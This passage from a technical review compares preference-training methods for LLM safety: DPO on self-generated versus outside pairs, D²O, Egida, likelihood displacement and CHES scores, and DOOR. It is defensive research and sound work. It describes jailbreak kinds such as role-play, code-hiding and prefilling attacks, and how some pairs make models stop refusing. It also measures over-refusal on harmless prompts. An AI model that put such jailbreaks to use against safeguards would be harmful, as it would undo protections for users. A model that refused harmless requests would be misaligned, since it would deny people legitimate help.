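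That margin is probably too narrow. All six models answered the same 100 prompts, and they come in pairs from three families, so their results are not independent. The tables also give only one result for each model and method, so they don't show how much the ASR would vary between training runs. The advantage over pooled data is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Applying a paired test to the answers behind the seven-way comparison could detect smaller differences without any new training. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used McNemar's test to compare models on the same 218 harmful requests. This paired test is based only on prompts where one model succeeds and the other fails.

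### Does the judge decide the winner?

Training on a model's own pairs ranks first only by GPT-4o's scores. By the keyword measure, which checks for stock refusal phrases, pairs pooled from eleven models gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on five models and tied with own pairs on Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled pairs had an average ASR of 36%, compared with 54% for own pairs.

Differences in wording may explain much of this reversal. Wang and colleagues give example answers to a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The model trained on the pool replied, "Sorry, but I can't complete this task." The model trained on its own responses replied that the instruction was not appropriate for the platform. Both refused, but a keyword list could easily miss the second reply. Menezes and colleagues found a similar problem when they read six answers that their refusal detector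 had not flagged as refusals. Four were refusals in unexpected wording, and only one was a real safety failure.

GPT-4o is therefore probably the better judge. The result also doesn't depend on counting only scores of 5 as attacks. Every model's average GPT-4o score, on a scale of 1 to 5, was lower with its own pairs than with the eleven-model pool, although the two averages for Mistral-7B-v0.3 were close (1.30 against 1.32).

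The test prompts are another limitation. Wang and colleagues used the first 100 in AdvBench, and the one they print is a plain request with no jailbreak. According to *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), slight changes to a prompt can shift the ASR significantly, and in some configurations they moved outputs from safe to unsafe more than 60% of the time. A model that refuses these 100 requests might still answer reworded versions, so rewording the prompts could also change how the datasets rank.

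### Have other experiments found the same?

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and again found that models trained on their own pairs were the safest. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one set of training prompts. No other group seems to have repeated the full comparison, but several have run relevant experiments.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) provide the main evidence that safety training doesn't strongly need the model's own responses. They trained three instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,406 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Every pair had one safe and one unsafe response, and neither came from the model being trained. DPO cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 3% for a role-play jailbreak, and from 29% to 2% for a jailbreak that discourages the usual refusal phrases. Over-refusal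 rose from about 21% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues had measured an average ASR of 26% after training on human-labelled pairs from the same family of datasets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Guan and colleagues started from models already trained for safety and used a learning rate 100 times higher, though they updated only a small set of added parameters. The attacks and judges also differed.

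Their comparison of two datasets is more useful because it changes the labels but keeps the source the same, with Alpaca models writing the responses in both. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, pairs with one safe and one unsafe response worked better than pairs from the original, unfiltered dataset, even though that dataset was more than ten times as large. This supports the idea that clean labels account for much of what researchers might otherwise credit to the source.

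Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times on their 1.7-billion-parameter models, and it failed each time. Two attempts used pairs from outside sources. The other paired the model's own good refusals with its own harmful answers, so both the source and the labels should have been right. After this training, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

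They describe the final reward margin, $\beta m$, of about 1 as perfect, but the margin has no maximum. At 1.03, a pair still has a weight of 0.26, about half its starting weight, so the model could have learned more from the pairs. Training may have been too short or too weak. With 16 test prompts, the true refusal rate could also have been as high as 19%. The three attempts used different data and two generations of the model, so we can't use them to rank the sources, but they show that matched, correctly labelled pairs don't guarantee a safer model.

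Self-generated responses can help even without negatives. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models to imitate safe responses that the models had written themselves, using no rejected responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses from Qwen3-1.7B fell from 53% to 29%. Training on SafeChain, a dataset with the same prompts but outside responses, lowered it only to 47%. However, Lee and colleagues told the model to refuse harmful prompts when it wrote the training data, so the source of the responses isn't the only difference.

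*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports almost the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. Its method trains a teacher model, then uses it to train another model. Removing self-generated data from the teacher's SFT left safety scores about the same but lowered nearly all the general ability scores. This was also supervised training, so the result casts doubt on a general rule about self-generated data and safety but doesn't contradict the DPO results.

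The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a method closer to direct pairing, in which the chosen response was always a human-written refusal and the rejected one was the trained model's own answer. The resulting model refused too much, whereas the directly paired models in the seven-way comparison refused too little. Both methods paired outside responses with the model's own, so the source alone can't explain why they failed in opposite ways.

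## Does the preferred response have to come from the same model?

Index SLM and the directly paired models did badly with outside chosen responses, but researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center succeeded with the same combination. They paired other models' safe answers with each trained model's own harmful ones, and the trained models became much harder to jailbreak.

### Egida: other models' refusals against a model's own failures

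In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) took 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets. They applied 20 kinds of jailbreak to each request, such as hiding it inside computer code, and named the resulting collection of about 62,000 prompts Egida. They held back nine jailbreaks and three topic groups (health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances) for testing.

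The researchers ran four models on the training prompts: the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct, and the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct. They kept each model's harmful answers as its negatives, which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. These negatives were on-policy at the start of training, because each model had written its own in response to the jailbroken prompts used in training.

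The chosen responses came from Mistral 7B v0.3 and Phi 3 Small. These models saw the request without the jailbreak and were told to answer as safely as possible. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the answers, and the researchers reviewed the ones they used. When both models gave a safe answer, the researchers used Mistral's, since Phi's were mostly one-line refusals. They paired the same safe answer with every jailbroken version of a request. The chosen responses were therefore off-policy both because another model wrote them and because it was answering a different prompt.

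After DPO, attack success rates on the unseen topics and jailbreaks fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen model kept improving steadily. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was already safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain the difference.

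The experiment shows that a model can learn from refusals from another source paired with its own failures. It doesn't show that this is the best combination, because no run used negatives from another source or preferred responses from the trained model. Llama Guard 3 also both filtered the preferred responses and scored the final tests, so some of the improvement could reflect its particular criteria for a safe answer. In a check of 1,000 answers, its labels matched those of human reviewers about 78% of the time, excluding answers the reviewers were unsure about. The reviewers agreed with one another about as often.

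### Over-refusal in the Llama runs

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also the safest, they rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% by about 4,000. That model's answers to open-ended knowledge questions moved much further from the reference answers, though its multiple-choice scores did not drop noticeably.

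The smaller Llama developed the same problem when the researchers greatly expanded its training set with prompts from other datasets. With 50,000 examples, it refused 35% of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70% of a harder subset. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The researchers used a keyword test for all these figures, so an answer that began with "I'm sorry" and then helped could count as a refusal.

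The make-up of the pairs probably contributed to the over-refusal. Every prompt in Egida is dangerous and every chosen response is a safe reply, so a model that refused everything would satisfy the loss. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tried mixing in general preference data but advised against it because every mixture they tested left the model less safe. They report only attack success rates for those mixtures, so it is unclear whether the general data would have reduced over-refusal.

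### The reverse case: a model's own answers against outside negatives

An older experiment, *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), used the opposite combination, with harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF as the rejected responses and the model's own answers as the chosen ones. The researchers distrusted the dataset's preferred answers, with some reason, since 47% of its pairs contained two unsafe answers and only 37% contained one safe and one unsafe.

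Their method, D²O (distributional dispreference optimisation), draws $K$ of the model's own answers to each prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and treats them as a group that should beat the harmful answer $y_l$. As before, $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho(y_i)-\alpha\log\rho(y_l)\right)\right].$$

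The loss falls when the model's own answers have gained more log-probability on average than the harmful one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two sides, and Duan and colleagues set both to 0.1. With equal constants and $K=1$, the loss is ordinary DPO with a self-generated chosen response. The general version allows a different reference model on each side, but the experiments used the original model for both.

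Averaging gives some protection against harmful chosen responses. Suppose ten of a model's eleven answers have a margin of 30 over the negative, while the eleventh is harmful and still has a margin of 0, perhaps because pushing down the negative also pushes down similar text. DPO on eleven separate pairs would give the ten good answers a weight of 0.047 each and the harmful one a weight of 0.5, so the harmful answer would get just over half of the total upward push. In D²O all eleven share one weight, so the harmful answer gets about 9% of the push.

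The table shows results for Alpaca-7B. The harmfulness score comes from a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Lower is safer, and the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 |
| SFT | dataset's preferred answer | – | −0.35 |
| SFT | own answers | – | −1.44 |
| DPO | own | own, ranked by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 |
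| DPO | dataset's preferred answer | dataset's other answer | −1.02 |
| DPO | own answers | dataset's harmful answer | −2.97 |
| D²O | own answers, averaged | dataset's harmful answer | −4.27 |

DPO's score improved from −1.02 to −2.97 when the model's own answers replaced the dataset's preferred answers. That is almost as good as DPO on the full dataset, which had about 21 times as many pairs and scored −3.16. Averaging the model's answers, as D²O does, improved the score further on the same data.

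The run with the model's own answers also used 154,176 chosen responses, eleven per prompt, against 14,016 in the other run. Quantity doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because D²O with a single answer per prompt was still less harmful than DPO on the original pairs. Its helpfulness suffered badly, though, and improved as $K$ rose.

A more serious problem is how Duan and colleagues obtained the answers. They added moral instructions to the prompts, such as to leave out anything dangerous, illegal or biased, and removed them before training. When they sampled answers without these instructions, D²O scored 1.09, barely better than the untrained model's 1.36. Training that only pushed down the harmful answers, with no chosen responses, scored −0.91. Using Alpaca's ordinary answers as chosen responses was therefore worse than using none, presumably because many of them were harmful. The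 instructed answers helped because they were safer, and coming from the same model wasn't enough by itself.

The DPO run in which Alpaca generated both responses fits this reading. It had the least distribution mismatch of any DPO run in the table but the worst score. GPT-3.5 only picked the less harmful of the two responses, so the preferred one could still be harmful.

Alpaca models generated the outside answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model being trained was also an Alpaca. Switching to self-generated chosen responses may therefore have changed the safety of those responses more than their style. Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2-1.5B, which they had first fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions. DPO on the original pairs lowered its harmfulness from 5.61 to 4.30, while D²O lowered it to −3.81. But the two methods differ in their loss as well as their chosen responses.

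The harmfulness score, where lower is better, changed little on Phi-3-mini, which its developers had already trained for safety. It was −14.93 before further training, −14.64 after DPO on the original pairs and −15.13 after D²O. Training the model to imitate its own instructed answers, without negatives, gave the best score, −15.50. Using GPT-4o to select better self-generated answers for D²O improved the harmfulness score only slightly, to −15.35, but raised the helpfulness score from −2.16 to 0.78.

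### What an outside answer costs

A calculation by Lee and colleagues helps to separate the two things that a chosen response does: it makes the model safer, and it changes how the model writes. Let $a$ be the probability that the starting model's answer to a prompt passes a safety filter. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ be the model's own distribution over answers that pass, rescaled to sum to one. If training aims at some distribution $r$ that contains only passing answers, its divergence from the starting model is

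$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\log a+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}).$$

The first term is the change that safety requires. For a model that answers safely 1% of the time, it is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. The second term is the extra change from writing safe answers differently from how the model would, and it is zero only when the target matches the model's own safe answers. Another model's refusals usually increase this term. But every such $r$ is equally safe by the filter's standard, so the formula gives a reason to expect side effects from outside answers, but no reason to expect those answers to be less safe.

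Lee and colleagues' experiments with supervised training gave broadly similar results. They had two small reasoning models from different families write safe answers, then trained each on the other's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved by 14.3 points on a safety average that combines harmful responses and over-refusal, compared with 8 points when trained on its own answers. But both models became worse at reasoning when trained on the other's answers, and Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

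A larger DeepSeek model also did better on safety with outside data. Its average safety score (lower is better) was 13.6 after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, and 19.1 after training on its own answers. But the model trained on STAR-1 refused 12% of harmless test prompts, compared with 1.6% for the one trained on its own answers.

Getting safe answers from the model itself also takes some intervention. Lee and colleagues told their models to refuse, much as Duan and colleagues used moral instructions. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling without the instruction and keeping a prompt only if all five answers passed the filter. On Qwen3-8B, this slightly worsened the safety average, from 19.6 before training to 21.3. If each answer passes with probability $a$, a prompt is kept with probability $a^5$, so a prompt that the model handles safely half the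 time is kept only about 3% of the time. The method therefore discards the prompts on which the model most needs training. Adding an instruction avoids this, but the answers are then no longer exactly what the model would write in response to the plain prompt.

### Response drift

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) use the term "response drift" for the difference in tone or structure between ready-made training answers and those the target model would write. They suspected response drift would interfere with their method, which tries to give a model several independent ways of refusing. The method finds a pattern in the model's internal activations that triggers refusal, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this with each new pattern while keeping all the earlier ones blocked.

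To avoid drift, Coalson and Hong had each model write its own refusals to 5,000 harmful prompts and its own answers to 4,700 harmless ones. A keyword filter removed any harmful prompts the model had answered and any harmless ones it had refused. For comparison, they also trained Gemma2-2B on Llama-3-8B's refusals and the stock answers in the Alpaca dataset. Training on Gemma's own responses instead gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate and 5.6% higher compliance with harmless requests.

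The size of the first effect depends on whether 46.8% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. Gemma's average rate on the four attacks in this comparison was about 55% before training and 1.7% after training on its own text. If the reduction is relative, training on the outside text brought the rate down to about 3%, which is still a very large improvement. With 200 prompts per attack, the gap between 3% and 1.7% could be chance. If the difference is in percentage points, the outside text left the rate near 48% and training almost failed. The relative reading is more likely because Coalson and Hong express their headline reductions in relative terms.

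They suggest that the model learns artefacts such as style from outside answers, which is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation for the failure of direct pairing. But the training here was imitation, with no rejected responses, so the experiment can't show whether drift would do the same damage in DPO. It also replaced the refusals and the harmless answers together, so we can't tell which replacement mattered.

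Some evidence suggests that it matters where the answers to harmless prompts come from. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. To limit over-refusal, they added harmless prompts with answers from either an outside dataset or the model itself, after a classifier had checked the model's answers. Using the model's own answers lowered refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 15.2% to 5.2%. With a different set of refusals in the training data, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%.

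The training objective suggests a reason. For harmless prompts, training penalised any difference between the model's predictions at each token and those of a frozen copy, rather than teaching the model to imitate the answers. Using the model's own answers therefore kept its behaviour stable on text it was likely to produce, rather than on outside text it would rarely write. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the two datasets were not perfectly matched, and harmful responses rose modestly when training used the model's own answers. The result also concerns only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show that a refusal has to come from the model itself.

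### Why did outside answers work in Egida?

Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs, like those in Egida, set a chosen response from another model against a rejected response from the model being trained. The GPT-4o pairs still left the average attack success rate at 54%, but the experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Egida | GPT-4o pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | harmful ones only | all answers, including any refusals |
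| Chosen answers | filtered and reviewed for safety | used without a safety check |
| Starting model | chat model already trained for safety | base model after the researchers' own SFT |
| Learning rate | $10^{-7}$ (small models), $10^{-6}$ (large) | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Test prompts | unseen jailbreaks and topics | plain AdvBench requests |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o |

A difference in style can't be enough to make safety training fail, because Egida had one too. A model trained on Egida could have lowered its loss by learning to write like Mistral. This shortcut may have been less harmful in Egida because all of Mistral's chosen answers were safe replies to dangerous requests. Imitating them would make the model refuse more. GPT-4o was answering PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, some of which it could reasonably have answered in full, so its style was probably a less reliable sign of refusal.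 This is an inference from the two designs, and no experiment has tested it.

The most plausible explanation is that Egida's labels were verified. Training on Egida lowered the probability of harmful answers, whereas training on Wang and colleagues' direct pairs lowered the probability of whatever the model had written, so the effects largely cancelled out at first. Rebuilding Egida with each model's unfiltered answers as negatives would test this directly, but no published comparison does so.

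The starting model could matter just as much. If a chat model already refuses harmful requests made without a jailbreak, a refusal may be its next most likely answer to a jailbreak. Suppressing its harmful response may then be enough to bring the refusal back, wherever the chosen response came from. That would also explain why 2,000 pairs were enough for most of the gain. A model with weaker safety training has to learn more from the chosen response. Testing this would require training a base model and its safety-trained version on the same kind of pairs, which neither study did.

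The learning rate is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues trained for three passes through 10,000 pairs in batches of 8, which is about 3,750 updates. A single pass through the largest Egida dataset would take about 800 updates for a small model, at a fifth of the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far training can move each parameter, and this limit was about 23 times higher for Wang and colleagues' models. Gentler training may do less damage, but the loss on the GPT-4o pairs collapsed within the first few steps, so a model would probably learn the same shortcut in a short run. Guan and colleagues' models also became much safer despite a far higher learning rate. Neither Egida nor the seven-way comparison tested whether changing the learning rate changed the result.

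The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The seven-way comparison doesn't report attack success rates from before DPO. If its models began at 80%, direct pairing improved them by about as much as Egida improved its models. The tests also differ, and a chat model that refuses nearly every plain AdvBench request can still fail against jailbreaks. Testing both sets of trained models on both sets of prompts, before and after DPO, would show how much the results actually conflict.

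## When do self-generated pairs fail or make a model less safe?

Self-generated pairs work poorly for a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. If a developer samples two answers to the lock question, both will probably be refusals, and training on the pair will only teach the model to prefer one refusal to the other. Razin and colleagues trained two models mostly on such pairs, and both became much less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

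### Preferring one refusal to another

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, small chat models that already had some safety training. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. They ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

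On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the data contained only unsafe prompts and never ranked a non-refusal above a refusal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, which left very few useful pairs. If Llama refused about 74% of the time overall, then at most about 9% of the prompts, or roughly 33 out of 370, could have produced one refusal and one non-refusal.

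The drop in refusal rates seems to come from the similarity of the two responses in a pair, whichever one is preferred. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases. The reward model could have favoured softer, more accommodating refusals, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

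The damage also happened quickly. With 370 pairs in batches of 32, one pass through the data takes about 12 updates. But the learning rate was ten times the one in Wang and colleagues' seven-way comparison. Razin and colleagues had picked the largest rate at which the training loss still fell, so a lower rate might have done less harm.

### How training on "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen refusal loses probability during training. This is harmless if the probability shifts to another refusal, but not if it shifts to a harmful answer. To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and DPO trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never". In some runs, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

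To pick its next word, a language model turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding and compares it with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, called an unembedding. The dot product of the two is the word's logit. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's unembedding.

In a simplified example, these vectors have only two coordinates, one for negation and one for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) because it is more emphatic, and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), the vector for "Yes". The table shows what happens if the hidden embedding starts at (1, 2) and training moves it in that direction.

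| Word | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.665 | 0.488 | 0.119 |
| Never | 0.245 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| Yes | 0.090 | 0.488 | 0.880 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" widens by 2 with each step, so the loss falls as intended. But both words express negation, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what made "No" the right answer. The same could happen with two refusals to the lock question. If the rejected refusal is the firmer one, the difference between them may point towards the guide to opening the lock.

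The geometry can be similar in real models, which have thousands of coordinates. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving in the direction of that difference does little to favour "No" itself and can favour unrelated or opposite words.

The one-word experiments are less alarming than they first appear. In OLMo-1B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 in all eight stable runs. By the 25th update, however, most of the probability had moved to " no", the same answer in lower case with a leading space. Gemma-2B, after the same initial fine-tuning, showed much smaller shifts towards "yes". The shift to the wrong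 answer can therefore be temporary. The safety runs lasted only about 12 updates, so they may have ended during such a shift, and it is unknown whether longer training would have restored the refusals.

### Why independent probabilities can't produce the effect

In the imaginary model with four answers to the lock question, each answer had its own logit, so a DPO update would always make the chosen answer more likely.

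Razin and colleagues prove this for a slightly more general case, in which the responses are single words and the hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed, so that training changes only the word vectors. The log-probability of the chosen word then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=c\,\lVert h\rVert^2\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $c$ is positive and depends on the pair's weight in the loss. No factor on the right can be negative, since a probability is never more than 1, so the chosen word can't become less likely. Displacement in a single pair of one-word responses requires the hidden embedding to move, which changes the logits of all words together.

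Razin and colleagues use this result to argue that the squeezing effect can't fully explain displacement. In the one-word setting where Ren's analysis is exact, the upward push on the chosen word cancels the squeezing. Longer responses allow other interactions, so both explanations could apply to real models.

In a dataset with many pairs, displacement can also come from one pair affecting another. If one pair rewards a word that a second pair penalises, and the model represents the two prompts similarly, training on the second pair lowers the word's probability on the first prompt. Pairs of refusals are especially prone to this because the same stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that", can be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another.

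### The CHES score

To predict which pairs will cause displacement, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h^w_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Let $h^l_k$ be the equivalent for the rejected response. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h^w_k\Big\rVert^2.$$

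- $\sum_k h^w_k$ adds up the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, giving one vector for the whole response. $\sum_k h^l_k$ does the same for the rejected response.
- The angle brackets denote the dot product of these two vectors. It is large when they are long and point the same way. It estimates how far pushing down the rejected response also drags down the chosen one.
- The last term is the squared length of the chosen response's vector. It estimates how far the direct push on the chosen response raises it.

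A high score means the drag is large relative to the lift. The full theory multiplies each dot product between two positions by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions there and can be negative. The CHES score sets all the coefficients to 1. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% were positive in the three models and two datasets the researchers checked.

The score still worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability.

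Two simpler measures failed the same test: edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Similar wording, a common meaning of "hard negative", is therefore a poor guide to which pairs will backfire.

The plain score is sensitive to length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the dot products between positions in UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a long rejected response raises the score just by adding more terms. For the safety experiment, the researchers used a length-normalised version that replaces the sums with averages, dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

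Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher normalised scores than pairs with one of each. Computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data and no safety labels, yet most of the pairs it identified were ones a developer would have wanted to remove.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues found that removing high-scoring pairs, changing the loss and replacing the data each prevented the fall in refusals. The table gives approximate numbers of pairs, calculated from the size of the training set.

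| Training | Pairs | Learning rate | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on self-generated pairs | 370 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | large fall |
| The same with an added SFT term | 370 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | no fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores | 18 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | a larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on "gold" pairs from other models | 370 | $10^{-6}$ | no fall |

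The SFT term adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss, so training also directly raises the chosen response's probability, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers gave the SFT term an advantage by choosing the $\lambda$ that produced the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

Filtering also reduced the amount of training. Eighteen pairs don't fill a batch of 32, so one pass through them is a single update, while a pass through the full data is about 12. Less training could account for some of the avoided damage, but not for the rise in refusals. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated the effect of filtering from the effect of less training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Xu and colleagues follow similar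 reasoning when they discard pairs whose two responses have the same safety label.

The gold pairs were off-policy but did better than on-policy data. They came from SORRY-Bench, which includes human-labeled responses from a range of models. Each pair combined a random refusal with a random non-refusal. Training on them raised the probability of the chosen responses, even though other models had written both responses in each pair.

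This doesn't show that other models' responses are better in themselves, because the contrast within each pair seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. Every gold pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, but few of the self-generated pairs did. The filtered pairs raised refusal rates too, even though they were on-policy. The learning rate also confounds the comparison, since it was five times lower for the gold pairs.

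Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's own pairs made it safer than pairs from any other source. The difference may come from the starting models. Wang and colleagues used base models after a fairly short round of SFT, so the best and worst of a model's responses may often have included a harmful one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused too consistently for two samples to provide a contrast between safe and harmful responses. On-policy pairs may therefore work best on models that still fail fairly often.

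Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully on general tasks, where displacement may often be benign because many different answers are acceptable. They don't claim that DPO usually makes models less safe. Their theory covers any loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so the problem isn't limited to DPO.

### A good margin with no change in behaviour

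Self-generated pairs can also fail when the two responses contrast clearly. When Menezes and colleagues paired their small Brazilian Portuguese model's own refusals with its own harmful answers, the model learned to rank the training pairs but still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. This result came from the second of two training rounds, which lasted 153 updates. The first lasted 24 and changed almost nothing. Both rounds used $\beta=0.1$.

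Likelihood displacement can't explain this failure, because the chosen responses, which were refusals, became more likely. The second round ended with an average reward of 0.85 for the refusals and a reward margin of 1.03, so the harmful answers had an average reward of −0.18. Dividing these rewards by $\beta$ gives the changes in log-probability, a rise of 8.5 for the refusals and a fall of about 1.8 for the harmful answers. A typical refusal had therefore become almost 5,000 times more likely, and a typical harmful answer about six times less likely.

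Menezes and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between scoring a text and writing one. DPO calculates a response's probability by giving the model the response's text up to each token and checking how likely the model finds the next one. When the model writes its own answer, it must choose the first token itself. If it begins with "First, insert", it doesn't matter that a complete refusal has a much higher probability.

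Suppose a refusal is 40 tokens long and its opening token has a probability of 0.0001. If training spreads a gain of 8.5 in log-probability evenly over the tokens, each becomes about 1.24 times as likely, and the opening token's probability rises only to about 0.00012. If the whole gain goes to the opening token, its probability rises to about 0.49. The margin is the same in both cases, but the model will refuse often only in the second. Menezes and colleagues don't break the gain down by token, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

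Their attempts with outside data also failed. One used harmful text from a Portuguese web corpus and, in their words, "over-optimized". The other used about 28,400 ready-made pairs on the second generation of the model. Switching between on-policy and off-policy negatives was therefore not enough to make DPO work here.

Supervised training on refusals did work. The researchers fine-tuned the same second-generation model on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers and general data. Its refusal rate on 218 new harmful requests rose from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%.

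The difference between the losses suggests why. SFT produces a large gradient on any refusal token to which the model still gives low probability, including the first, and this gradient shrinks only as the token becomes probable. DPO instead measures change relative to the reference model. A refusal can become thousands of times more likely than it was under the reference model and still be very unlikely, even though the pair now contributes much less to the gradient.

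The evidence is limited. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters and was strongly inclined to comply, the test used only 16 prompts, and the on-policy attempt used the first generation of the model. No run compared SFT and DPO on the same self-generated refusals. The safest lesson is to judge safety training by the answers a model writes rather than by its margin on stored pairs.

### Training refusal and suppression separately

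Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's focus on the gap between two responses makes it poorly suited to teaching refusal. Their alternative, DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), replaces the single margin with two separate goals. One makes the refusal more likely and the other makes the harmful answer less likely. The loss is

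$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x\oplus y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, with the opening tokens of the harmful answer, $y_{l,<k}$, appended to the prompt $x$ (denoted by $\oplus$). The cut-off $k$ is chosen at random. For the lock question, the model might see the request followed by "First, insert a" and have to continue with a refusal. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. It also gives the model a chance to recover from a bad first token.

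The second term is negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making a model less likely to produce certain text. As before, $\rho(y_l)$ is the factor by which training has changed the harmful answer's probability. Differentiating the term shows that it pushes the harmful answer down with a weight of

$$2\,\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, it is about 0.013 once that answer's log-probability has fallen by 50, while the weight on the refusal stays at 1. In DPO, the same fall would shrink the weights on both answers to about 1.3% of their starting values, even if the refusal had become no more likely.

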